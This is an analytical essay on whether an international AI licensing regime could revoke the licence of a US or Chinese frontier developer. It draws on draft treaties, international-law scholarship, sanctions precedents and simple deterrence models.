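# Whether an International Regime Can Sanction a Superpower's National AI Champion

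## What revoking a national champion's licence would involve

Under an international licensing regime for frontier AI, only approved developers could build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and all of them would follow the same rules. Revoking a licence would mean withdrawing that approval after finding that the developer had broken the rules. No such regime exists, though researchers have proposed versions of one and some have published draft treaties. Most of the companies that would need a licence work in the United States or China, the two AI superpowers, whose governments treat the technology as a race against each other. Revoking one of these companies' licences would therefore mean confronting its government as well as the company.

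A national regulator that revokes a bank's licence can count on courts and police to close the bank. An international body has no courts or police of its own, and no customs officers to stop shipments, so it has to rely on states to enforce its decisions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than license firms. It would check that each country meets minimum standards of oversight, much as existing bodies do for aviation and shipping, and national regulators would deal with the developers in their own countries. The paper favours this over a corps of international inspectors partly because states with leading laboratories fear that inspections would leak their technology.

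Under this design, the developer's national regulator issues the order to stop work. If the regulator refuses, the international body can take no further action against the firm and can act only against the country, by withdrawing its certificate. A different treaty might let the body license developers directly, but someone would still have to enforce the order where the developer keeps its computers.

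### What the developer would lose

A developer depends most on permission to train and sell its models. It can carry on with what it has after losing its foreign customers, but must stop if it loses that permission, provided that someone enforces the order. Its main data centres and most of its staff are usually within reach of a single government, its home government, which has legal authority over its main operations.

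Revoking a licence would also mean cutting off the developer's supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, which few companies can make. Trager and colleagues suggest that certified states should refuse to export such hardware to uncertified ones. The United States already does much of this to China on its own authority. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under an American export licence is the second-tier H200, and in mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. An international body could therefore use chips to penalise a Chinese developer only if membership had first brought chips that Washington now withholds.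 *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks on that system left out export controls. If the developer were American, the refusal would have to come from the countries that manufacture Nvidia's chips or supply the machines for making them, because Nvidia is itself an American company.

Trager and colleagues also propose that certified states ban imports of any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. The ban could cover even a car or a medicine if engineers had used an uncertified country's model to design it. This breadth makes the penalty severe, because it would hurt exporters who had broken no rule, and they might press their government to make the offending developer comply. The ban would also hurt the importing countries, which would have to do without the goods or pay more for them elsewhere.

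Members would also share benefits under the same proposal. The organisation, or a sister body, would spread safe AI technology to countries that lack it and offer to monitor firms for governments without the staff to do so. A poor country might hesitate to give that up, but a frontier developer would hardly miss it, since it already makes the kind of technology the others hope to receive.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds under its own direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. A powerful state determined to rescue a developer could therefore move the work into a military programme, where the revocation would no longer apply.

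### Champions, owned and otherwise

A national champion is a firm whose success a government treats as a national interest and protects, whether or not the state owns the firm. Ownership changes how a penalty works, though perhaps less than one might expect.

If the developer is state-owned, the state is the only party to punish. The treasury covers the losses, and the regulator who should enforce the revocation answers to the same people as the managers who broke the rules. But the government can comply quickly if it decides to, because there are no shareholders to sue it.

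A penalty on a private developer can frighten its owners, lenders and foreign customers even if it doesn't sway the government protecting it. But that government can make up the losses with contracts and subsidies, or forbid anyone within its reach to cooperate with the penalty. In 2026, China ordered companies not to comply with US Treasury sanctions on several "teapot" (small independent) refineries for buying Iranian oil, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government prepared to do this for refiners that aren't national champions would presumably do more for its leading AI company.

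Some private developers are only hosted, meaning that the government has legal authority over them but no particular stake in their success. These are not champions, and revoking their licences would work much as it does for a bank. But a hosted firm can quickly become a champion, because a government that is indifferent to it, or even investigating it, may decide that protecting it is in the national interest once a foreign body tries to shut it down.

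The leading American developers are private companies, as are most of the Chinese ones, so in practice the argument is mostly about whether their governments would protect them. The signs suggest that the American government would. Donald Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But these statements are about the industry as a whole. A country with several frontier developers could lose one and keep its lead, and its government might give up a single offender to save the others from a trade ban.

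### Where revocation can fail

A threat is credible when its target expects the enforcer to carry it out because the enforcer would find it worthwhile. To be credible, revocation has to get through three steps, and a home government can interfere at each.

Revoking a licence first requires a finding that the developer broke a rule. The rule must be precise enough for a breach to be identified, there must be evidence of the breach, and some body must be willing to declare it. Most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers, and the home government decides whether outsiders may look. It can reasonably cite secrecy when it refuses, since Trager and colleagues warn that states might use a monitoring body to get at a laboratory's technology. They also warn that members might use the organisation for political ends, and any government whose champion was accused would make the same complaint,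 sincerely or not.

States must then impose the penalty. Enforcement is expensive, so every state would prefer to leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues offer an ingenious solution by making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certification, so states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the penalty. This should work well when one or two members fail to enforce it. If thirty fail to do so because they all depend on the same superpower, the organisation must either decertify all thirty or overlook the violation, and a superpower is well placed to organise such a joint refusal.

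It can do so through retaliation, which is harm that the target or its government inflicts on those who impose a sanction. When the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2025, China put export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers find hard to replace. Supplies fell for the United States and other countries, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments have since called a truce, which currently runs only to 10 January 2027.

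Last, the penalty must hurt enough to change what the developer does. The chip controls offer a small example of the dispute over absorption, a target's ability to bear a sanction without changing its conduct. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent agrees that China is trying to build its own chips, which he says is why it has ordered few H200s, but he says it is "probably many years behind". Both sides have an interest in making these claims. The small number of orders is consistent with either account, since it is evidence that China is willing to go without the American chip but little evidence of how well it manages without it.

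A little arithmetic brings out how the steps combine. Let *p* be the chance that a violation leads to a finding, *q* the chance that states act on the finding, *L* the developer's loss if they do, and *G* its gain from breaking the rule. For a developer that cares only about such sums, the threat deters when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*.

If *p* and *q* are each one half, the loss must be more than four times the gain for the firm to comply. An unprotected firm might well face a loss of that size. A champion's government can lower *p* by refusing inspectors, *q* by threatening the enforcers and *L* by paying compensation. It may also raise *G* if it counts a lead over its rival as part of the prize. Real companies also care about other things, such as their reputation, so the formula probably understates how often they would comply. Even so, under the formula a government can protect its champion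 by bringing just one of *p*, *q* or *L* close to zero.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their talks fall far short of a regime that could revoke a national champion's licence. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

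The September visit, from the 23rd to the 25th, produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries would hold a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with a round in November, and would open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the same agreements but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models before their release, which is the closest the two governments have come to the subject matter of a licence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),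 which reports his remarks, also notes that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails when he agreed to the alert system.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added a commitment on military AI, known chiefly from Bessent's account. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no *major* operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. The two countries had reached no further agreement on AI by 5 December. Their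 leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these agreements provides for licensing or penalising a developer. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary and purely American. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and added "we won't allow that to happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Xi has been more receptive, and in July he called for shared rules and technical standards. Beijing gives up little by supporting them while Washington refuses, and nobody has yet asked China to accept a foreign body's ruling against a Chinese developer.

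American policy may change, and a serious accident could change it quickly. Two questions would then need separate answers. The first is whether anybody could sanction a superpower's champion. That depends on power and incentives, and past sanctions, trade rulings and treaties offer evidence. The second is what would follow if nobody could. A regime that failed against the United States and China might still restrain developers everywhere else, and some people would think that well worth having. Whether the other members agreed would depend on the regime's legitimacy, meaning their belief that it has the right to make rules and deserves compliance apart from fear or reward. They might be asked to accept a written exemption, like the one the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five nuclear-armed states, or an exemption might develop in practice as violations by American and Chinese developers went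 unpunished.

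## The case that revocation can bind only weaker members

Sceptics expect revocation to work against a developer in a small country and to fail against an American or Chinese champion, even if neither superpower is unusually lawless. Enforcement falls to states, and each decides for itself whether punishing a violator is worth the trouble. Punishing a weak state does the enforcers little harm, while punishing a superpower can harm them more than the violation did.

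### Treaties without an enforcer

In the best-known modern statement of this outlook, *The Limits of International Law*, the American law professors Goldsmith and Posner (2005) argue that international law matters but has less power than officials, lawyers and journalists believe. In their account, states make international law to serve their interests, and it doesn't lead them to comply against those interests, so they violate it when their interests or the balance of power change. Goldsmith and Posner especially doubt that treaties can solve collective action problems among many states, in which everyone gains from general restraint but each gains more if only the others show it. A licensing regime would face that problem twice, because its members would have to restrain their own developers and also take on the burden of punishing another country's.

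Posner later developed the point with the economist and lawyer Alan Sykes. In *Economic Foundations of International Law*, they assume that without a world government, agreements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that a state must believe other states will punish it for a violation. On this view, an international AI body's finding against a developer would matter only as information that a breach had occurred.

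One weakness of Goldsmith and Posner's theory is that it deliberately leaves out any preference states may have for obeying the law. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, shares their premise that states are rational and selfish, but objects that assuming law has no influence of its own does not prove it. He also thinks selfish states can bind themselves more tightly than Goldsmith and Posner allow. In trade negotiations, for instance, a country will make a concession to one partner without compensation because it gains from another partner's concession elsewhere. He adds that their six case studies may illustrate their claims but are too few to establish claims so broad.

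These are good objections to a general theory of international law, but the sceptical case about AI depends only on the much narrower claim that two particular governments would put their interests first in a technology that both already treat as a race.

### The enforcer's calculation

The earlier formula for deterrence, *p* × *q* × *L* > *G*, took the chance that states would act on a finding as given. A second model shows where that chance comes from. Here *q* has a different meaning: it is the chance that a sanction works, in the sense that the target returns to compliance. Let *b* be what the enforcer gains from restored compliance, *c* the enforcer's own cost of imposing the sanction, and *r* the retaliation it expects. The enforcer acts if

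*q* × *b* > *c* + *r*.

The target then compares its loss under the sanction, *L*, with its gain from continuing to break the rule, *g*. It gives way if

*L* > *g*.

The numbers in the table are invented and show only how the model works.

| | Small member | Superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sanction works (*q*) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Enforcer's gain from compliance (*b*) | 20 | 20 |
| Enforcer's own cost (*c*) | 2 | 8 |
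| Expected retaliation (*r*) | 1 | 25 |
| Expected gain (*q* × *b*) against total cost (*c* + *r*) | 16 against 3 | 2 against 33 |
| Does the enforcer act? | Yes | No |
| Target's loss (*L*) against its gain from continuing (*g*) | 50 against 10 | 15 against 40 |
| Would the target give way? | Yes | No |

Against the small member, the enforcer would spend 3 for an expected gain of 16, and the target would rather comply than lose 50. Against the superpower, the enforcer would spend 33 for an expected gain of 2. Even if the enforcer went ahead, the target would probably accept a loss of 15 to keep a gain of 40.

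The superpower result is hard to overturn by changing one number. If the sanction were certain to work, the enforcer would still gain only 20 and lose 33. If the superpower promised not to retaliate at all, the enforcer would still lose 8 for an expected gain of 2. Arguably, *b* should be larger for a superpower, since a violation at the frontier could endanger everybody while a small member's developer may be years behind, but with *q* at 0.1, *b* would have to exceed 330. Several numbers would have to change together. With *q* at 0.6 and *r* at 2, for example, the enforcer could expect to gain 12 and lose 10.

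The two inequalities are also connected. An enforcer that knew *L* was smaller than *g* would set *q* at zero, so the 0.1 in the table represents the chance that it has misjudged the target. A heavier penalty would therefore make both the target more likely to give way and enforcers more likely to try.

Size matters in this model only because it brings protection. Suppose the small member hosts a data centre on which a superpower's champion depends, and the superpower threatens to punish anyone who acts against that member. Once *r* rises above 14, the enforcer does not act against the small member either. "Weaker members" therefore means members without a strong protector.

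The model omits some reasons for acting. An enforcer may accept a loss today to deter the next violator, and a rival may lose very little by suspending its own obligations in response to a breach.

### Two rulings that great powers ignored

Sceptics usually support the theory with two cases, one against each of today's AI superpowers.

In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours, taking the case to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Washington argued that the court had no authority over the matter, and stopped taking part when the judges disagreed. The Reagan administration also dropped the country's general commitment to accept the court's jurisdiction, according to The Japan Times' *How to avoid war in the South China Sea* (2016). In 1986 the court found for Nicaragua and ordered the United States to pay reparations,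 which it refused to do.

Nicaragua could still turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the UN Charter, which lets a state that has won a judgment go there if the loser doesn't comply. But the United States is one of the Council's five permanent members, any of which can veto a resolution, and it vetoed the attempts to make it comply. Nepali Times' *International law meets an age of impunity* observes that the veto rules out Council enforcement against any permanent member. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, goes further, arguing that the Council fails whenever a permanent member is fighting a war or supporting someone who is, as its founders designed it to.

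In early 2013, the Philippines challenged China's claims in the South China Sea before a tribunal formed under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China replied that the dispute concerned sovereignty, which the tribunal had no power to decide, and stayed away from the hearings. The tribunal ruled against China in July 2016. Fortune (2016) called the defeat enormous but noted that nobody could enforce the ruling, and reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry had a detailed rebuttal ready at once. Opinio Juris' *Why China Will Ignore the UNCLOS Tribunal Judgment* (2015) had predicted eight months earlier that China would probably get away with ignoring the ruling. Nine years after the ruling, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described China as having built military installations on disputed reefs and ignored the legal decisions against its claims.

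The day before the award, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers* (2016) that China would behave as great powers always had. He argued that the courts in The Hague are for small powers, and that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in the member's own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. His examples include Russia, which refused to pay compensation to the Netherlands after seizing a Dutch ship in 2013, and Britain, which disregarded a 2015 ruling against the marine reserve it had declared around the Chagos Islands.

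The words "in its own view" make that claim almost impossible to refute, because if a great power obeys a ruling, one can always say that it didn't consider the matter vital. Rappler, a Philippine news site, replied that Allison had overlooked major powers that first rejected a verdict and later complied, since even they want respect. Russia, for example, settled with the Netherlands in 2019 and paid part of what it owed. Late compliance is valuable in a dispute about a ship or a reef, but it would be much less so in frontier AI, where a developer that obeyed a stop order three years late would already have trained several more generations of models.

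The two cases are also weaker evidence about sanctions than about courts. Nobody cut off American trade over Nicaragua or withheld supplies from China over the reefs, so neither case shows what a superpower does under a serious penalty. A sceptic would answer that the absence of a penalty is itself evidence, because every possible enforcer weighed the consequences and decided against acting. That is plausible, but other governments may have cared little about Nicaragua's harbours, and they would probably care more about a dangerous AI system.

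A licensing body should worry more about how the superpowers got out of their commitments. Both had agreed in general terms to let judges settle disputes, then said the particular dispute was not covered. If an AI treaty left out military systems, a government could get out just as easily by calling its champion's forbidden training run military work.

Defying the South China Sea ruling still had drawbacks for China. It began a diplomatic campaign against the ruling before the tribunal had issued it, and China-US Focus noted that China had to give something up for the support of friends such as Russia and Cambodia. China would hardly have made this effort if it had thought the ruling meaningless. But it could bear these drawbacks, and it kept the reefs.

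### A harsher view of China

Allison treats the great powers as much alike, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026) distinguish China from the United States in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they accuse China of consistently taking the benefits of its trade agreements and then using its national power to stop its partners from enforcing the obligations. They expect the same with an AI treaty, with courts and regulators in the United States holding American companies to it while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies can ignore it. They argue that China favours international rules because it means to cheat and because it is behind, so a general slowdown would help it catch up.

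They doubt that inspectors could stop this. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping the number, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to count. They put the likelihood that a treaty would really limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". (A footnote discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this estimate.)

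The article offers little evidence about China's treaty record. Its sweeping statement about trade agreements rests on one example, the decline of the American telecoms manufacturer Lucent, and it does not compare the obligations China has kept with those it has broken. Its picture of the United States is also rather flattering, since American courts did not make the Reagan administration obey the Nicaragua judgment. If American law did hold American companies to an AI treaty, the regime would bind the United States but not China, and Dodge and Hochberg give this as a reason for Washington to stay out.

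They think sanctions can hurt China, but they object to putting an international body in charge of them. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and they think the present advantage in these supplies could last as long as ten years under the right policies.

### Why states keep most treaties

Governments seem to break their agreements much less often than one would expect if power explained everything. Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under-secretary of the Air Force, built a rival account on this observation. In *On Compliance* (1993), they start by assuming that states generally tend to comply. They admit that nobody can prove this, and ask how one should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

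They give several reasons for the assumption. Governments have limited time, so once a treaty is in force, officials follow it by routine instead of recalculating its value every week. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and sometimes discover those interests during the negotiations. Most officials also feel that they ought to keep their country's promises.

Chayes and Chayes think that states that fall short of a treaty seldom do so deliberately. The rule may be vague, or the government may lack the means to carry it out. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without help, so punishing them would have achieved nothing. The remedy in such cases is assistance,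 discussion and more openness about what everyone is doing. A treaty also doesn't need perfect obedience, just as drivers on American motorways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police are content to stop only the worst offenders.

Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Relying on them may even weaken compliance. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of private contracts in which the threat of outside punishment seems to reduce people's willingness to keep their word. Governments may not react as individuals do.

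Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but argue that this proves little. They imagine a school board member who wants to show that cutting rehearsals did no harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds equally few in both. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. Similarly, states avoid signing treaties they expect to break.

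It therefore matters how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no agreement. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the deal. To support a cut of 5 per cent, each country must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever can support a cut of at most about 37 per cent. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain from the violation, which is the condition *L* > *g* again. The punishment need not match the harm done to others or look fair.

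Several famous agreements look shallow by this measure. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Polluters made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Where states tried something harder, they cheated more. After the great naval powers agreed in the 1920s to limit their warships, Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent over its announced size, and the United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit.

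Two arms control treaties don't fit this argument. The INF treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and START later cut the two sides' strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that such treaties look deep only by comparison with a Soviet system that was about to collapse. That explanation relies somewhat on hindsight, since nobody knew in 1987 that the collapse was coming. The treaties show that rival superpowers can sometimes accept deep limits without a higher authority to enforce them.

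Their most useful example for a licensing regime concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but ships typically discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Almost all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain or turn away any ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. This sanction comes close to revoking a licence, and it worked. But a port can do without one tanker far more easily than a country can do without trade with the United States or China.

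### When the prize is a lead in frontier AI

Chayes and Chayes are probably right about many of the breaches an AI regime would face. Two engineers might read a testing threshold differently, or a national regulator might have too few staff to check a training run. Discussion and assistance would settle most of these cases, and revoking a licence over them would be foolish.

Chayes and Chayes's account is much less convincing when a government lets its champion continue a forbidden training run because stopping would give the lead to its rival. By their own argument, routine favours compliance only until officials have good evidence that circumstances have changed. Officials will constantly have such evidence in a field where the best model may be out of date within months. Tolerating small excesses, as the police do with speeding, doesn't help much if a few months of forbidden work are enough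 to gain the lead. Chayes and Chayes expect security treaties to demand strict compliance because the stakes are so high, but the examples of strict enforcement they cite, all involving nuclear weapons, are South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea and Iraq, none of which is a great power.

Superpowers do sometimes listen to lawyers when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the belief that force would need approval from the Organization of American States helped persuade President Kennedy to choose a naval quarantine over an immediate air strike. Chayes and Chayes say that the law did not decide the matter. It influenced how the United States acted against the missiles but did not prevent it from acting.

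A superpower would also help write the AI treaty, knowing it might one day want to break it. Downs and colleagues think that political leaders facing this prospect in trade agreements choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they badly need to. If Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing rules the same way, they could both sign sincerely and obey for years, and still have made sure that a champion would never lose more from revocation than it stood to gain by breaking the rules.

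The best precedent for the opposing view is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. Chayes and Chayes use it to show that a promise changes the meaning of an act. Without the treaty, a new Soviet missile defence would have been a military problem, and the United States would have answered in kind. A defence that breached the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and damaged relations for years. But it was the United States, a rival of similar strength, that had the power to make the Soviet Union regret a breach, and no international body could have done so.

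## The case that a rival power or a coalition can enforce the rules

People who think a licensing regime could bind the United States and China tend to rely on a rival strong enough to punish a breach, as the 1972 missile-defence treaty did. That rival, or a coalition of states, would punish the violator by withdrawing a benefit the violator had gained from cooperation.

### Enforcement by exclusion

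Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that a legal system can enforce its rules without police, by denying offenders the benefits of cooperation and membership. They call this outcasting, and use it to answer the old objection that international law cannot be real law because it has no police. For example, medieval canon law forbade the Church to execute anyone, but a Church court could excommunicate an offender. Under the most severe form of excommunication, his neighbours had to carry out the sentence by refusing to talk, eat or do business with him.

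Treaties often rely on their member states to enforce the rules. Members of the Universal Postal Union may stop delivering mail to and from a country that refuses to reciprocate. A country that exceeds the Montreal Protocol's limits can lose its right to trade in the chemicals the treaty controls.

Hathaway and Shapiro think careful design can solve many of the problems sceptics raise. A treaty can make exclusion compulsory when it places a heavy burden on the states that impose it, and can bring in other members when the victim is too weak to hurt the violator alone. States can't sensibly answer some breaches, such as torture, in kind, so the European human rights system threatens the worst offenders with expulsion from the Council of Europe, which would deprive them of many unrelated benefits.

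Hathaway and Shapiro use Libya as an example of enforcement by a coalition. In 1992 the Security Council ordered all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya over the bombing of two airliners, one of them above Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya eventually surrendered the suspects for trial, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003. Hathaway and Shapiro think sanctions by Britain, Chad and Niger alone would have achieved little.

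Libya is a poor guide to the superpowers, though, because it had no veto in the Security Council and most countries lost little by shutting it out. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that exclusion favours the powerful, because a group loses more by excluding a member that contributes a lot. They add that exclusion has little effect on a state with few benefits left to lose, such as Burma under its military rulers. China is partly in that position over AI, because Washington already withholds the best American chips.

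### What an injured state may lawfully do

A state injured by another state's breach of an international obligation may take countermeasures without waiting for an international organisation to act. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits against the state that broke the obligation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. Countermeasures must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and must end when the other state complies.

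Hathaway and Shapiro illustrate the practice with a 1978 dispute over air travel. An American airline was flying passengers to London, where they changed to a smaller plane for Paris. France said the change of planes broke its air agreement with the United States, and sent one flight back to London without letting anyone off. The United States responded by ordering French airlines to file all their schedules for American routes. The two governments then agreed to arbitration, and Washington lifted its order.

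The United States and France were allies, and neither country's security was at risk. But the United States acted on its own judgement, so France could not delay the response by disputing the charge. A licensing regime would need to act as quickly, because a developer could soon turn a forbidden training run into a finished model.

A finished model raises a difficulty that the airlines did not, because the violator could stop training, announce that it was complying again and keep the model. The injured state may use countermeasures to obtain reparation as well as to end the breach, so it could insist that the developer delete the model, but it would be hard to prove that no copy survived.

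After a material breach, an injured state can also suspend the treaty itself under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A breach is material if, for example, it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Either party to a bilateral treaty may suspend it if the other commits such a breach. In a treaty with more parties, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example, and a treaty limiting frontier AI training would probably qualify too.

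Suspension fits an AI treaty better than a countermeasure. A countermeasure excuses a state's breach only towards the violator, so if the United States exceeded its training limit to punish China, it would also be breaking its promise to Japan and every other member. Suspension under Article 60 could free it from the limit towards all of them.

### A threat that pays for itself

This release from the treaty changes the calculation that made sceptics doubt enforcement. In the earlier model, the enforcer gained only if the violator gave way. A superpower that drops its own limits gains even if the violator holds out, because it is no longer restricting its own AI development while its rival advances.

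Let *f* be the value of that freedom, compared with staying bound while the other side cheats. As before, *q* is the chance that the violator gives way, *b* the gain from restored compliance, *c* the enforcer's own cost and *r* the retaliation it expects. The injured power now acts if

*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *f* > *c* + *r*.

The threat can be credible even if nobody expects the violator to give way. In that case, *q* is zero and the condition becomes *f* > *c* + *r*, which can still hold.

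In the earlier invented example, the enforcer lost 33 by punishing a superpower, because it broke off trade and suffered heavy retaliation. It should lose less by resuming its own training. Suppose the direct loss is 2 and the expected loss from retaliation is 10, with *b* still at 20.

| Value of release (*f*) | 8 | 16 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the injured power act even if the violator were certain to hold out (*f* > 12)? | No | Yes | Yes |
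| Would it still prefer that the violator complied (*b* > *f*)? | Yes | Yes | No |

A regime needs something like the middle column. When *f* is 8, the injured power would complain but keep to the treaty. When *f* is 30, it would act at once, but it would rather race than keep the treaty, so it might welcome a violation or even invent one. Hathaway and Shapiro recognise this problem in trade, where governments like an excuse to raise tariffs, and their remedy is to require a ruling first. In an AI regime, a ruling would remove the speed that made self-help attractive, and the accused might be able to block it.

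The violator's incentives also change if the rival resumes training. The violator complies if its loss, *L*, exceeds its gain from continuing, *g*, and much of *g* comes from training while the rival has paused. In the earlier table, *L* was 15 and *g* was 40. If the rival's return cut *g* below 15, the violator would do better to comply.

The mechanism works unevenly between the two superpowers. If a Chinese developer broke the rules with Beijing's protection, the United States could resume training with more computing power than China has, so the American *f* would be large. It might be too large, because many American officials think their country's lead keeps it safe. If an American developer broke the rules, China would be just as free to resume, but it would gain less from doing so because it is short of chips. Small members have no frontier training to resume, so their *f* is close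 to zero, and only a superpower can make this threat against another.

### The objection that punishment ends the regime

If the injured power carries out the threat, both superpowers will be training AI without limits, and the regime will have lost the two members it most needed. Hathaway and Shapiro warn more generally that too much outcasting can bring down the whole system, because outcasting enforces promises by breaking others. The INF treaty on missiles collapsed this way. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, but this did not bring Russia back into compliance, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either.

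One reply is that the injured power could match the violation with one extra training run of the same size and then return to the limit, without abandoning all its commitments. That would be proportionate and would leave the violator no lead. But a second violation would justify a second matching run, and the limit would rise in steps that both sides could call lawful.

A more serious problem is that a licensing regime has to protect everyone from dangerous systems as well as protect each superpower from being left behind by the other. Answering one forbidden training run with another restores the balance between the superpowers but doubles the danger to everyone else. Protecting safety requires a different kind of penalty, such as lost trade or a refusal to let the violator train again.

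Defenders can fairly argue that a threat succeeds when it never has to be carried out, as with nuclear deterrence. A government that knows its violation would end the regime may decide to keep the rules. This argument is persuasive for a large, open violation but less so for a small one, because the injured power would have to either overlook it or destroy a treaty it still wanted.

### How the MIRI draft would handle a founder's violation

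A complete draft treaty helps show where these ideas would hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it soon. The draft is much stricter than a licensing regime. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some openly released models of 2025 had already passed. Still, a licensing regime could borrow its rules about who decides and who punishes.

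Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council takes positive decisions only by consensus. A technical body with its own Director-General sits below the Council, and each Council member can veto that body's decisions. The commentary defends the arrangement as a reflection of where power over AI lies.

Suppose an American developer secretly exceeds the limit and the US government protects it. Under Article XI, China would raise its concern, and the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If China found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Article X requires the Council's consensus for such an inspection, so the United States could block it.

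China could then ask the Council to find a violation. A finding would let the Council demand extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But a finding is a Council decision, and neither Article III nor Article XI makes an accused member step aside, so the United States could block it. China could do the same to protect a Chinese developer. A French or Brazilian developer would have no such protection if Washington and Beijing agreed. The draft allows the Council to add members, but this would add vetoes and leave the existing ones in place.

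The technical body could not bypass a founder's veto for long. It can order a pause when monitoring reveals worrying behaviour in a model, but either founder can veto the order. In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone to tighten the training limits. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, and they would apply to every country, not only the offender.

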